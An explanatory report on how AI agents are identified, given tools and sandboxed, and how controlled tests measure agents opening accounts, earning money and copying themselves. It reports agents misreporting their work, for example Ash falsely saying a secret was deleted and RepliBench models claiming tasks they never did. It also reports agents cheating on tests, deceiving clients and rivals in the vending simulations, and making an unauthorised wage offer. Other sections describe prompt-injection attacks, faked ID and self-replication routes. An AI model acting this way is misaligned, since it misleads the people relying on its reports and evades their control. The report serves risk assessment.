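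Proof that a human exists doesn't show that the human approved a particular action. *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposed protocol that would link a single action to evidence that a person was present and approved it. But NIST warns that people who get constant approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. Hackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one.

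| Method | Which software? | For whom? | What may it do? | Who can revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, but not necessarily the particular agent | Not shown | Not shown | The operator, or a website that blocks it |
| SPIFFE | The particular program | The firm that runs it | Left to the firm's other rules | The firm |
| OAuth 2.0 | The application that received the token | The account holder | The tasks the token covers | The account holder or the service |
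| Company registry | Each registered agent | The firm, and often a named owner | Whatever the firm has set | The firm's administrators |
| Proof of a human | Not shown | A real person, without a name | Not shown | The company that verified the person |

### Know your agent

Banks must know their customers, and some people in finance want a similar practice for agents. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides "know your agent" into five checks:

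- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and which legal person is ultimately behind it?
- **Capability:** what can it do, and with which model and tools?
- **Authority:** what may it do, with which accounts and within what limits?
- **Provenance:** which instructions, data and tool calls led to this action?
- **Recourse:** who can pause the agent, withdraw its permission or put things right?

Provenance adds a fifth question to the hotel's four, which is where the agent's instruction came from. Lund's agent might have a genuine owner and a valid token but be cancelling her booking because of an instruction that an attacker hid on a web page. Capability and authority are separate because an agent that can sign a transaction may not have permission to sign it for a particular client. Gong also wants firms to keep checking agents, since an agent can change its model or tools after it has passed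 a check.

Registering an agent proves much less than passing these checks. ERC-8004 is a design for public registries of agents on a blockchain. Gong cites research which found that many entries in these registries were placeholders rather than working agents.

### Standards in late 2026

Firms can already identify the agents they run. NIST considers SPIFFE, OAuth and similar standards a good starting point for this, though they will need further development. Public websites have a harder problem, because they don't control their customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

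In February 2026, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promised voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One aim was to keep logs that trace an action to an agent and then to the person who gave the agent permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

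The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In mid-November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*) still listed a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.) NIST has made more progress on the underlying security, and in September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

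The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords, is working on agent identification for consumer services. On 28 April 2026, it announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its payments group is developing specifications from Google's AP2 and a related Mastercard system. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the gap these groups hope to fill: services have no consistent way to verify what a user wanted and can't reliably check which agent they are dealing with. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on linking agents to users as "still in early phases".

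Other groups are working on overlapping proposals. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, tries to sort out the drafts under discussion around the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Two independent teams had given their proposals the same name, AAuth. Meanwhile, companies are releasing products. McConvey (2026), in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, reported new shopping agents in September while FIDO, Visa and Mastercard were still working on ways to identify them.

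Chan expects companies to build most of this without much government help. The clear exception is official ID, because only a government can give services a way to check that its documents are genuine. The EU's digital identity wallets could provide such a check. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that FIDO sees the wallets as part of the foundation for trusted agents.

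### Do missing standards hold back harm?

Standards bodies tend to think agents need standards to reach their potential. Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, writes that without standards "the agentic opportunity stalls". FIDO has an interest in saying this. The claim may still be true of honest commerce, but it is less convincing when applied to harm.

An agent with its owner's password can already act in the owner's account, and a criminal's agent doesn't need a credential if websites mistake it for a person. The lack of standards for identifying agents therefore mainly restrains agents whose owners are careful enough not to share a password, and these are probably not the most dangerous ones.

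A credential requirement stops a harmful agent only if the service recognises it as an agent and then refuses it. Let d be the chance that a service recognises an unidentified agent, and s the chance that it refuses an agent it has recognised. The chance of stopping the agent is then

P(stopped) = d × s

With invented values of 0.5 for d and 0.2 for s, the service stops 10% of unidentified agents. A common standard could raise s a lot. Without a standard, a shop that refuses all unidentified agents also turns away many honest customers, because their agents have no credential the shop can check. Once most honest agents have such a credential, refusing the rest loses the shop far fewer customers. If s rises to 0.9, the service stops 45% of unidentified agents, but it can never stop more than the 50% it recognises, however good the standard is.

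Better agents will probably lower d. Chan suggests that websites could confuse agents with irrelevant content or with changes to the page that people can't see, but doubts that these defences will last as models become harder to mislead. A website can also look for visitors who work faster than a person could. An agent can avoid this test by slowing down, but it then loses some of its advantage over a human criminal.

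A service that asks every user for proof of identity doesn't need to recognise agents. Chan gives the example of a review site that requires a real-world ID, or at least a social media account, for every review. An agent then gains nothing by posing as human unless it can steal, borrow or fake an identity. Banks already require proof of identity from everyone who opens an account.

Chan and colleagues describe a gentler approach, in which a service gives agents a separate channel and lets them make more requests there than on the human site. This would give honest agents a reason to identify themselves. In an emergency, such as malicious text spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agent channel and keep serving people. But an agent could still avoid identification by using the human site. Chan and colleagues thought it might be urgent to encourage separate channels while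 agents still struggled with websites built for people. Much of that opportunity seems to have passed, since some agents now log in to customers' bank accounts.

Whether services refuse unidentified agents also depends on how much they lose when an agent does harm. A bank may have to refund a fraud victim, and a review site loses readers if its reviews are fake, so both have reason to be strict. A company that rents out servers loses little if a customer uses one to defraud strangers, unless the police or the company's own suppliers intervene. This weak incentive is a problem because a server is one of the few things an ownerless agent needs.

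### When a credential opens doors

Identity standards could also increase harm by leading services to admit agents they now block. Shikiar hopes good standards will let services accept agents "without added friction". The effect on harm depends on whether each service currently blocks agents or admits them.

| What the service does now | What it might do once honest agents have credentials | Likely effect on harm |
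|---|---|---|
| Blocks every agent it recognises | Admit identified agents | Rises, because agents can now make mistakes there |
| Lets agents use customers' passwords | Require a limited token | Falls, because each agent can do less |
| Accepts any agent | Refuse unidentified agents | Falls, if it can recognise them |
| Can't tell agents from people | Carry on as before | Little change |

United Airlines, which has said it will stop agents from booking tickets, is an example of the first kind. If it let identified agents book, some would book the wrong flights, and an attacker who hijacked one would have a valid credential. Banks are more like the second kind when they fail to keep out agents that use customers' passwords. A standard could lead more banks to offer the kind of limited connection that Schwab is preparing. NIST adds that connecting an agent securely also has to be easy, or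 customers will keep sharing passwords.

Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Standards will probably lead delegated agents to make more mistakes in total, because people will use agents in more places, but the average mistake will probably be smaller. Standards may change little for ownerless agents until companies that rent out servers and models start refusing customers who can't identify themselves.

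### Tracing and revocation

Even a service that admits every agent could benefit from identity standards after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent sends fraudulent invoices through ten websites, and each website's operator sees only a few of them and closes one account. A shared ID could let investigators connect all ten cases, find the sub-agents involved and perhaps identify the person responsible. Services could then block that agent without blocking every agent from the same company.

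Blocking an agent's ID is more effective the longer it takes the agent to get a new one, as with the spammers' merchant accounts. An ID that requires a passport check would be slow to replace, but an agent could replace one made from a cryptographic key as easily as it could create a new cryptocurrency wallet. A blocklist of self-made IDs would therefore do little against a determined attacker, although a service could limit what any new ID may do until that ID has a good record.

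Revocation also depends on someone noticing the problem. An agent whose owner has died may still hold valid tokens. If the tokens have an expiry date, the agent will be cut off if a person has to sign in to renew them, but not if software renews them automatically. Requiring owners to sign in every month might therefore do more against abandoned agents than much stronger cryptography.

### The cost to privacy

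All of this requires collecting information about people who use agents. Chan and colleagues warn that weaker anonymity could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. A leak could reveal users' identities and help attackers choose victims, since attackers could use a log of the websites an agent often visits to decide where to hide instructions for it.

One proposed remedy is for a trusted intermediary to hold the user's name. The hotel would know only that the intermediary can identify the user, and could ask for the name if something went wrong. Internet providers already do something similar when they give customers' details to criminal investigators. But the intermediary would attract hackers, and someone must decide who may demand a name and on what grounds. Chan and colleagues don't settle those rules, and they think some uses of agents shouldn't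 require identity binding.

Another remedy is to reveal less. World, for example, proves that an agent has a human behind it without naming the person. That is enough to stop one person from claiming a thousand free trials, but someone who loses money to the agent still doesn't know whom to pursue. A sensible rule might therefore require more identification as the possible harm grows. An agent would need nothing to read a web page, proof of a human to post a review, and a name held by an intermediary to rent a large server. Whistleblowers and others who most need anonymity mostly need to read and write, and under such a rule an agent could still do both for them without anyone holding their name.

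## How tools and sandboxes decide what an agent can reach

A credential can show a hotel whom an agent works for, but the agent needs tools to cancel the booking itself. Without tools, a model can suggest a list of steps, but "you become its hands" and have to carry them out, as Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

### From text to action

Suppose Priya asks her assistant to tell her landlord that the boiler has broken. The model behind the assistant can only write text, so it writes a request for other software to send the email. Going by Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the exchange would look roughly like this:

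1. The assistant's software gives the model Priya's message and a list of tools, with a description of each one and the details it needs.
2. The model writes a structured request that names the email tool and fills in its arguments, here the landlord's address and the text of the message.
3. The software reads the request and, if its rules allow, sends the email from Priya's account.
4. The software gives the model the result, such as "sent" or "no such address".
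5. The model either requests another tool or tells Priya that it has finished.

As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own," so the software that runs the tools can act as a check. At step 3, it could refuse to email strangers or show Priya the message first. But the model's only information about a tool is the tool's description and results. If the description is false, the model may call a tool that does something quite different from what the description says.

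### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared format for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools. The agent's software requests a list of these tools, then calls any of them in the same way, whether the tool fetches a weather forecast or deletes a file. Developers download MCP software more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase during 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

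*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General tools that can operate a whole browser or computer drove the rise. Tools with such open-ended reach made up 14% of those published but 45% of use. Stein measured use by downloads, which may partly reflect developers trying tools out.

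AI agents helped write 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A missing tool is therefore a weaker barrier than a missing bank account. An agent that can write code may be able to build the tool, but it still needs an account for the tool to log in to.

Agents can also reach things through other agents. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent let one agent hand a task to another, even one run by a different company. An agent that can't make payments might then get a purchasing agent to make one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents tend to treat the requests they receive as authorised.

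Honest requests can go wrong too. In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. A form with required fields for the airport and class would have made the agent ask for those details before booking.

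### Using software made for people

An agent doesn't need an API if it can use the same website or program as a person. Its software sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs a click or text to type, and the software does this and sends a new screenshot.

Agents are now good at short, ordinary desktop tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in the OSWorld-Verified test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), compared with a human baseline of 72.4% reported by gentic.news.

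Long tasks are harder for agents. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and average about 27 checkpoints each, according to Epoch AI. In a run that Steel.dev lists, Claude Opus 5 earned 68.3% of the available credit but fully completed only 31.4% of the tasks. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had fully completed 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the test, found that agents lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks, but seldom had trouble using the screen itself.

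If Opus 5 had a 68% chance of passing each checkpoint, independent of the others, it would finish a typical task about three times in 100,000. It finished nearly a third of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of them. An average score is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could complete a particular harmful route.

Agents can now use most ordinary websites without an API, although they work more slowly and the site has more chances to notice them. They can even end up with more access than an API would have given them, much as someone with a shared bank password can. Blocking one route may also do little to limit an agent's access. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or code run with an access token.

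### One assistant, three sets of permissions

Suppose Priya's assistant can browse the web and read her mail. She is considering letting it send mail too, and perhaps spend up to $300 a month without asking her. The table shows what might go wrong in each case.

| What the assistant may do | An honest mistake | A malicious instruction hidden in a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | It gives her the wrong date for a rent payment, and she pays a late fee | It searches her mail for private information, which may leak if it has any way to send data out |
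| Read and send mail | It sends a medical letter to the wrong Sam | It forwards her mail to the attacker, or sends her friends a scam in her name |
| Read and send mail, and pay | It pays a $280 bill that she had already paid | It does any of the above, and pays fake invoices until it reaches $300 |

Permission to send may be more dangerous than permission to pay. The cap limits how much money Priya can lose in a month, and her bank may recover some of it, but nobody can cap the damage from a leaked medical letter or undo the leak.

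Reading also carries some risk. Opening a web page sends a request to somebody else's server, so an assistant that can browse freely may be able to pass on what it has read. Many services send password-reset links by email, so access to a mailbox can lead to access to other accounts.

The "lethal trifecta" is Simon Willison's name for a dangerous combination: private data, content from strangers, and a way to send information out. MCP's maintainers use the idea in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) to explain why nobody can judge a tool in isolation. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds a second tool that can post to the internet. MCP makes it easy to combine the two without noticing what they can do together.

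The Decoder reports that hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. These are very good results, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also invent new methods and can choose weaker targets. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak sensitive data by presenting the request as a game. Withholding a permission, such as the ability to make payments, protects against both new and old methods because the agent can't take that action even if it is tricked.

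However, a limit only works if it is enforced. An MCP server can label its tools as read-only or destructive, but the maintainers stress that these labels are only hints, since a malicious server could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. A read-only token for an email account is much better, because the mail service itself will refuse to send anything.

Another option is to ask the user before a tool runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* (2026), recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol's July 2026 release made it easier for a tool to pause and ask for confirmation. The database company Supabase plans to use this feature before its tools create a project that costs money or run a command that would delete data.

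Like spending caps, these limits mainly restrain delegated agents such as Priya's. Only limits in other people's systems restrain criminals' agents and ownerless ones.

### What a sandbox limits

A list of permitted tools works less well when one of the tools runs code, because code can do many different things. A sandbox limits what the running program can reach, whatever the code tries to do. Sandboxes matter even for simple tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites MCP's documentation, which warns that a server on a user's computer runs with that user's permissions. Without a sandbox, a badly written weather tool might be able to read the user's tax returns.

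If an agent is fixing a fault in a shop's website, a good sandbox would give it a copy of the website's code and none of the other files on the computer. The sandbox would contain no saved passwords or keys, and would block the network or allow only a few addresses. It would also shut down after, say, an hour, so that an agent stuck in a loop couldn't run up a large bill.

These limits support one another. If someone leaves the key to the shop's customer database in the copied code, the agent can't use it while the network is off. If someone turns the network on so the agent can download a component, that does little harm as long as the agent has no keys to use. If both mistakes happen, the agent could delete the live database, and the person who makes the second mistake may not know about the first.

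One wrong setting in a sandbox is enough to allow some harms. Suppose a sandbox has four limits, each with an independent 5% chance of being set wrongly. The chance that all four fail is about 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 19%. An open network connection can be enough by itself when the agent's task is to attack computers, as Anthropic found in 2026 when a wrong setting connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the internet.

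Adding an agent can also weaken a barrier that worked well. Since 1995, browsers have generally prevented one website from reading a user's data on another. An AI browser's agent can see both sites, as the user can. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven such browsers in early 2026. In four of them, a malicious instruction on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

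Even a perfect sandbox does not prevent an agent from doing harm with a tool it is allowed to use. If Priya's assistant has permission to send email, it can send the medical letter to the wrong person without leaving the sandbox.

### From software to machines

An agent that can operate machines could break equipment, ruin samples or injure people. Anthropic is testing a Model Hardware Standard (MHS) with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. The standard lets agents operate devices such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers, which move small amounts of fluid between containers.

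Each device gets a driver, which is software that translates simple commands such as "read", which might get an incubator's temperature, and "write", which might change it. The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can do and which safety limits the driver will enforce. If the limit is 42°C, the driver should reject a command to heat the incubator to 60°C. The device's owner can describe the equipment in ordinary language or let an agent interview them about it, so a limit that nobody mentions might be missing.

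Connecting laboratory equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic writes that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated devices across three computers with incompatible interfaces, and the researchers ran one type of experiment about three times faster. The quantum computing company QuEra used an agent to develop a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time, a success rate that may be acceptable for a laser but not for a robotic arm that moves near people.

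MHS could abruptly expand what models can do, since those that can already plan experiments have mostly lacked a quick way to run them. It might also make practical laboratory skill less necessary for a biological attack, weakening one of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An owner who intends harm could change the driver's limits, and limits on single devices may not prevent dangerous combinations, such as two robotic arms that each move at a permitted speed and collide.

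For now, the agents need experts. Claude treated errors caused by foam in a protein sample as software bugs, and Genentech's researchers had to explain the real cause. MHS also doesn't work with devices that have no programming interface, but that may change quickly because Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add drivers and plans to make the standard open source. It also plans more safety tests and a roadmap for physical safety. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation will begin to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

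### How much access to give

Companies have so far been fairly cautious with agents that deal with outsiders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found that in mid-2026 firms commonly gave broad access to agents that helped their own staff, where a person or an automatic test could check the work. They commonly limited customer-facing agents to narrow tasks under strict controls. This made those agents less able to solve unusual problems, but the report found no clear commercial use yet for a highly autonomous agent in that role.

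The pressure to widen access is strongest elsewhere. Consumers can give a personal agent whatever access they like without asking a risk department. MCP's maintainers write that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. They also report that only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode. Firms have also complained about repeated consent prompts, and *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a single login for all of a firm's connected tools as a remedy. *Risks and Controls* says that fully automated systems may outcompete those that wait for a human because they are faster and more efficient, while the gradual loss of human control is barely recognized as a business risk.

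Some limits barely slow an agent down, though. The report describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that is allowed to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, its owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A second check just before the purchase would have taken a moment and prevented the mistake. Having a person approve every message would also have prevented it, but would have removed most of the reason for using an agent.

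Narrow defaults are therefore most justified for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending private data, deleting records or signing a contract. Priya's assistant could start with read-only access to her mail and ask for permission to send a particular message. These requests have to be rare and quick to answer, or she will probably grant permanent access to make them stop.

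## Controlled tests of agents opening accounts, earning money and copying themselves

Priya's assistant uses accounts and permissions she gave it. An agent without an owner would have to get these itself, and several groups have tested whether models can. Many of the tests use simulated websites, customers or identity checks, partly because a realistic test could mean committing fraud against a real bank.

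### Renting a server and passing an identity check

The broadest of these tests is AISI's *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. It divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. Twenty families of tasks cover these abilities. In some of them, the agent must:

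- sign up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message checks
- create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment
- fake a selfie and a matching ID card to pass a simple know-your-customer check
- copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures
- install copies of itself across a network, each of which must be able to do the same

AISI ran everything in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could. The best of the seven models it tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 in their hardest versions. But AISI counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 6.7% of the time would score 50%. That success rate may be enough for a sign-up form, which an agent can retry, but not for a step where each failure costs money or attracts attention.

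The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing a suitable server and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check. Some drew a crude ID card from simple shapes, while others used an image generator or combined the two. Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get model weights past more realistic defences.

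AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the test. The check partly measured how well models could make images, so the tested models' failure is weak evidence that a similar check would stop a newer model.

AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages (getting money and computing power) but worse at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself without being asked.

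An agent that averages 60% across four stages may still rarely complete all four. In an invented example, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each of the first two stages and a 30% chance of passing each of the last two would complete all four only about 7% of the time.

Other tests look at copying alone. *SOCK* (2025) gave eight models five tasks each in a controlled command line, where there was nothing to sign up or pay for, and the models completed 26 of the 40. In a 2026 test by the research group Palisade, success rose from about 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live in the Future. The Claude models installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves. An agent could still continue its work by passing its instructions to the new model, though that model might be less capable. These tests differ too much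 to form a single trend, but the installation step that AISI found weak in 2025 has probably become much easier for agents.

### Agents that already have computers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether agents working inside AI companies, where they don't need to rent anything, had the means, motive and opportunity to start an unauthorised, or "rogue", deployment.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and private information about how the companies used agents. The challenges included hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take a person weeks. They did best on projects like this, where they could easily check their progress.

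In assessing motive, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and relied more on real incidents and on what the companies' training methods rewarded. Overall, it concluded that a small rogue deployment was plausible but a large one would not have survived a determined effort to find it and shut it down.

This was a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not a measured success rate, and it applied to February and March 2026. It is still useful because these agents had the supporting resources that an outside agent would lack. If they could not have sustained a large deployment, an outside agent of similar ability would probably have struggled even with a free server. However, an AI company controls the whole system it is investigating, so an agent spread over ten hosting companies in several countries might be harder to remove than one inside the company.

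### Earning money from freelance work

An ownerless agent has to earn at least as much as it spends. The Remote Labor Index, built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests one way it might do this, using projects that people once paid freelancers to complete. According to Epoch AI, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI.

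Human judges compare each agent's work with what the professional delivered, and a project counts as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. The best agent now automates 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July 2026 and gives the figure as 16.1%.

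The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. They also gave it a client's brief, so it didn't have to find work.

The table gives a rough estimate, based on these figures, of what such an agent could earn. The average project was worth about $583 ($140,000 divided by 240), and the estimate assumes that a client would pay this for every project that met the professional standard and nothing for the rest.

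| Model | Projects done to a professional standard | Expected pay per attempt | Most the agent could spend per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |

The last column is an upper limit, and most projects cost less, so these agents may have been close to covering the cost of running their models. They would do worse if they succeeded mainly on low-paying projects, and better if they could predict which projects they were good at and turn down the others. That may be hard to predict, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. Some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours took them minutes, but they couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

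A dishonest agent might also be paid for bad work. When asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 made a malformed model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. An automated judge, which the testers had calibrated on older AI models, rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted. Clients who look only at the picture might also be fooled, at least until they try to use the 3D model.

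In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that an agent could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to win clients, ask about unclear instructions and get paid. A platform that checks identities could stop even a skilled agent before it started.

### Running a shop

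Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to see whether a model could run a business for a long time without losing track of it. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. It also has to deal with failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds and some suppliers that try to take advantage of it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

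In results from summer 2026, three models ran competing simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, although competition probably reduced its profits. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

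According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a real shop, customers who paid by card could ask their bank for a chargeback, and suppliers could refuse further orders. A simulation that leaves out these consequences overstates how profitable dishonesty would be.

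Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an agent called Claudius in a real shop whose customers were mostly Anthropic staff. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. In the second, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, so it could always see what it had paid for each item, research prices in a browser, and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. By the end of 2025, the shop had expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks.

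This looks like evidence that better complements help, but the model improved at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Claudius also depended heavily on people to deliver the goods, stock the shelves and check every purchase, because Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay suppliers itself.

People also stopped some of its worse decisions. Claudius was ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law bans. After a report of shoplifting, it offered, without authority, to pay an employee $10 an hour as a security guard, which was less than California's minimum wage. A second agent acting as its manager helped little, approving about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared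 many of its weaknesses, so it was much less useful than an independent check would have been.

### Agents with email and a server

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They set up six agents on the OpenClaw framework, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated server, where it could run any command, as well as storage, an email account and a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The email and chat services were real, though some of the private information in the inboxes was invented.

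An agent called Ash failed to register for an email account through its browser. People helped it sign up with Proton Mail, but its browser tool couldn't log in, so the people and a separate coding agent set up other email software. Ash sent its first email the next day. The agents occasionally solved long problems like this by themselves, but they usually needed help.

They also met a barrier that nobody had set up for the experiment. A website of research papers showed one agent a CAPTCHA instead of the paper it had requested, apparently because the request came from a data centre. Another agent suggested a different address for the same site, and that address worked.

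Once the agents had access, they did harm easily. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, then handed over the whole email with the number in it. When a researcher used the name of Ash's owner in an existing chat, Ash noticed that the account was different. But when the researcher opened a new private chat, Ash accepted the name as proof and deleted its own memory and instructions. Identity checks that covered every chat would have prevented this, even with the same model.

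Agents also failed when no impostor was involved. One researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. It wiped its local email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone, though the message remained on Proton's servers. In another test, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days.

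The agents resisted some attacks, including more than 14 versions of a fake administrator's command. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their study doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The agents also showed little initiative. OpenClaw regularly prompted them to work through a to-do list, which they could have used to pursue a goal on their own, but they nearly always waited for instructions. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this. An agent with no owner that behaved the same way would soon run out of money.

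### How the scores can mislead

A real bank's identity check could be harder to pass than RepliBench's simple one, because a bank may compare an applicant with other records or ask questions later. But the simulation may have been harder than reality in another way, because a real agent could look for a provider with no check or pay a person to open the account.

AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't copy itself, and that a model that can do them all still might not manage the whole sequence. The second claim is sound, but the first holds only if the tasks cover every route to self-copying. An agent that uses another company's model, for example, doesn't need to steal any weights.

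Models' behaviour during tests can make their scores too low or too high. In RepliBench, some models reported finishing tasks when they had done nothing, and some identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, so their scores may understate what they could do. Cheating can inflate scores by giving a model credit for a skill it lacks, for example when it finds the answer online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates in AISI's hacking tests ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

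Old test results usually understate what agents can do now. Ash's failure to register an email account dates from early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms among the tasks its newer model can take over. Astra scored 72.6% on the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long. Astra would probably do much better than Ash on a sign-up form, although a passport requirement could still stop it.

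### Ability or complements?

Ability was the main limit in most of these tests, partly because the testers had supplied the other things the agents needed. Agents on the Remote Labor Index are given software, a computer and a client's brief, and the best one still falls short on 84% of projects. Letting it join every freelance platform would not fix that. But the best agent's success rate rose sixfold in about nine months, so ability may not remain the main limit on earning for long.

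RepliBench's identity check is the clearest candidate for a missing complement, since every model failed it while doing well at the steps around it. But the models failed partly because they were bad at faking documents. Checks that a good fake can pass will become weaker as models improve, but requiring a real person with a bank account may remain effective.

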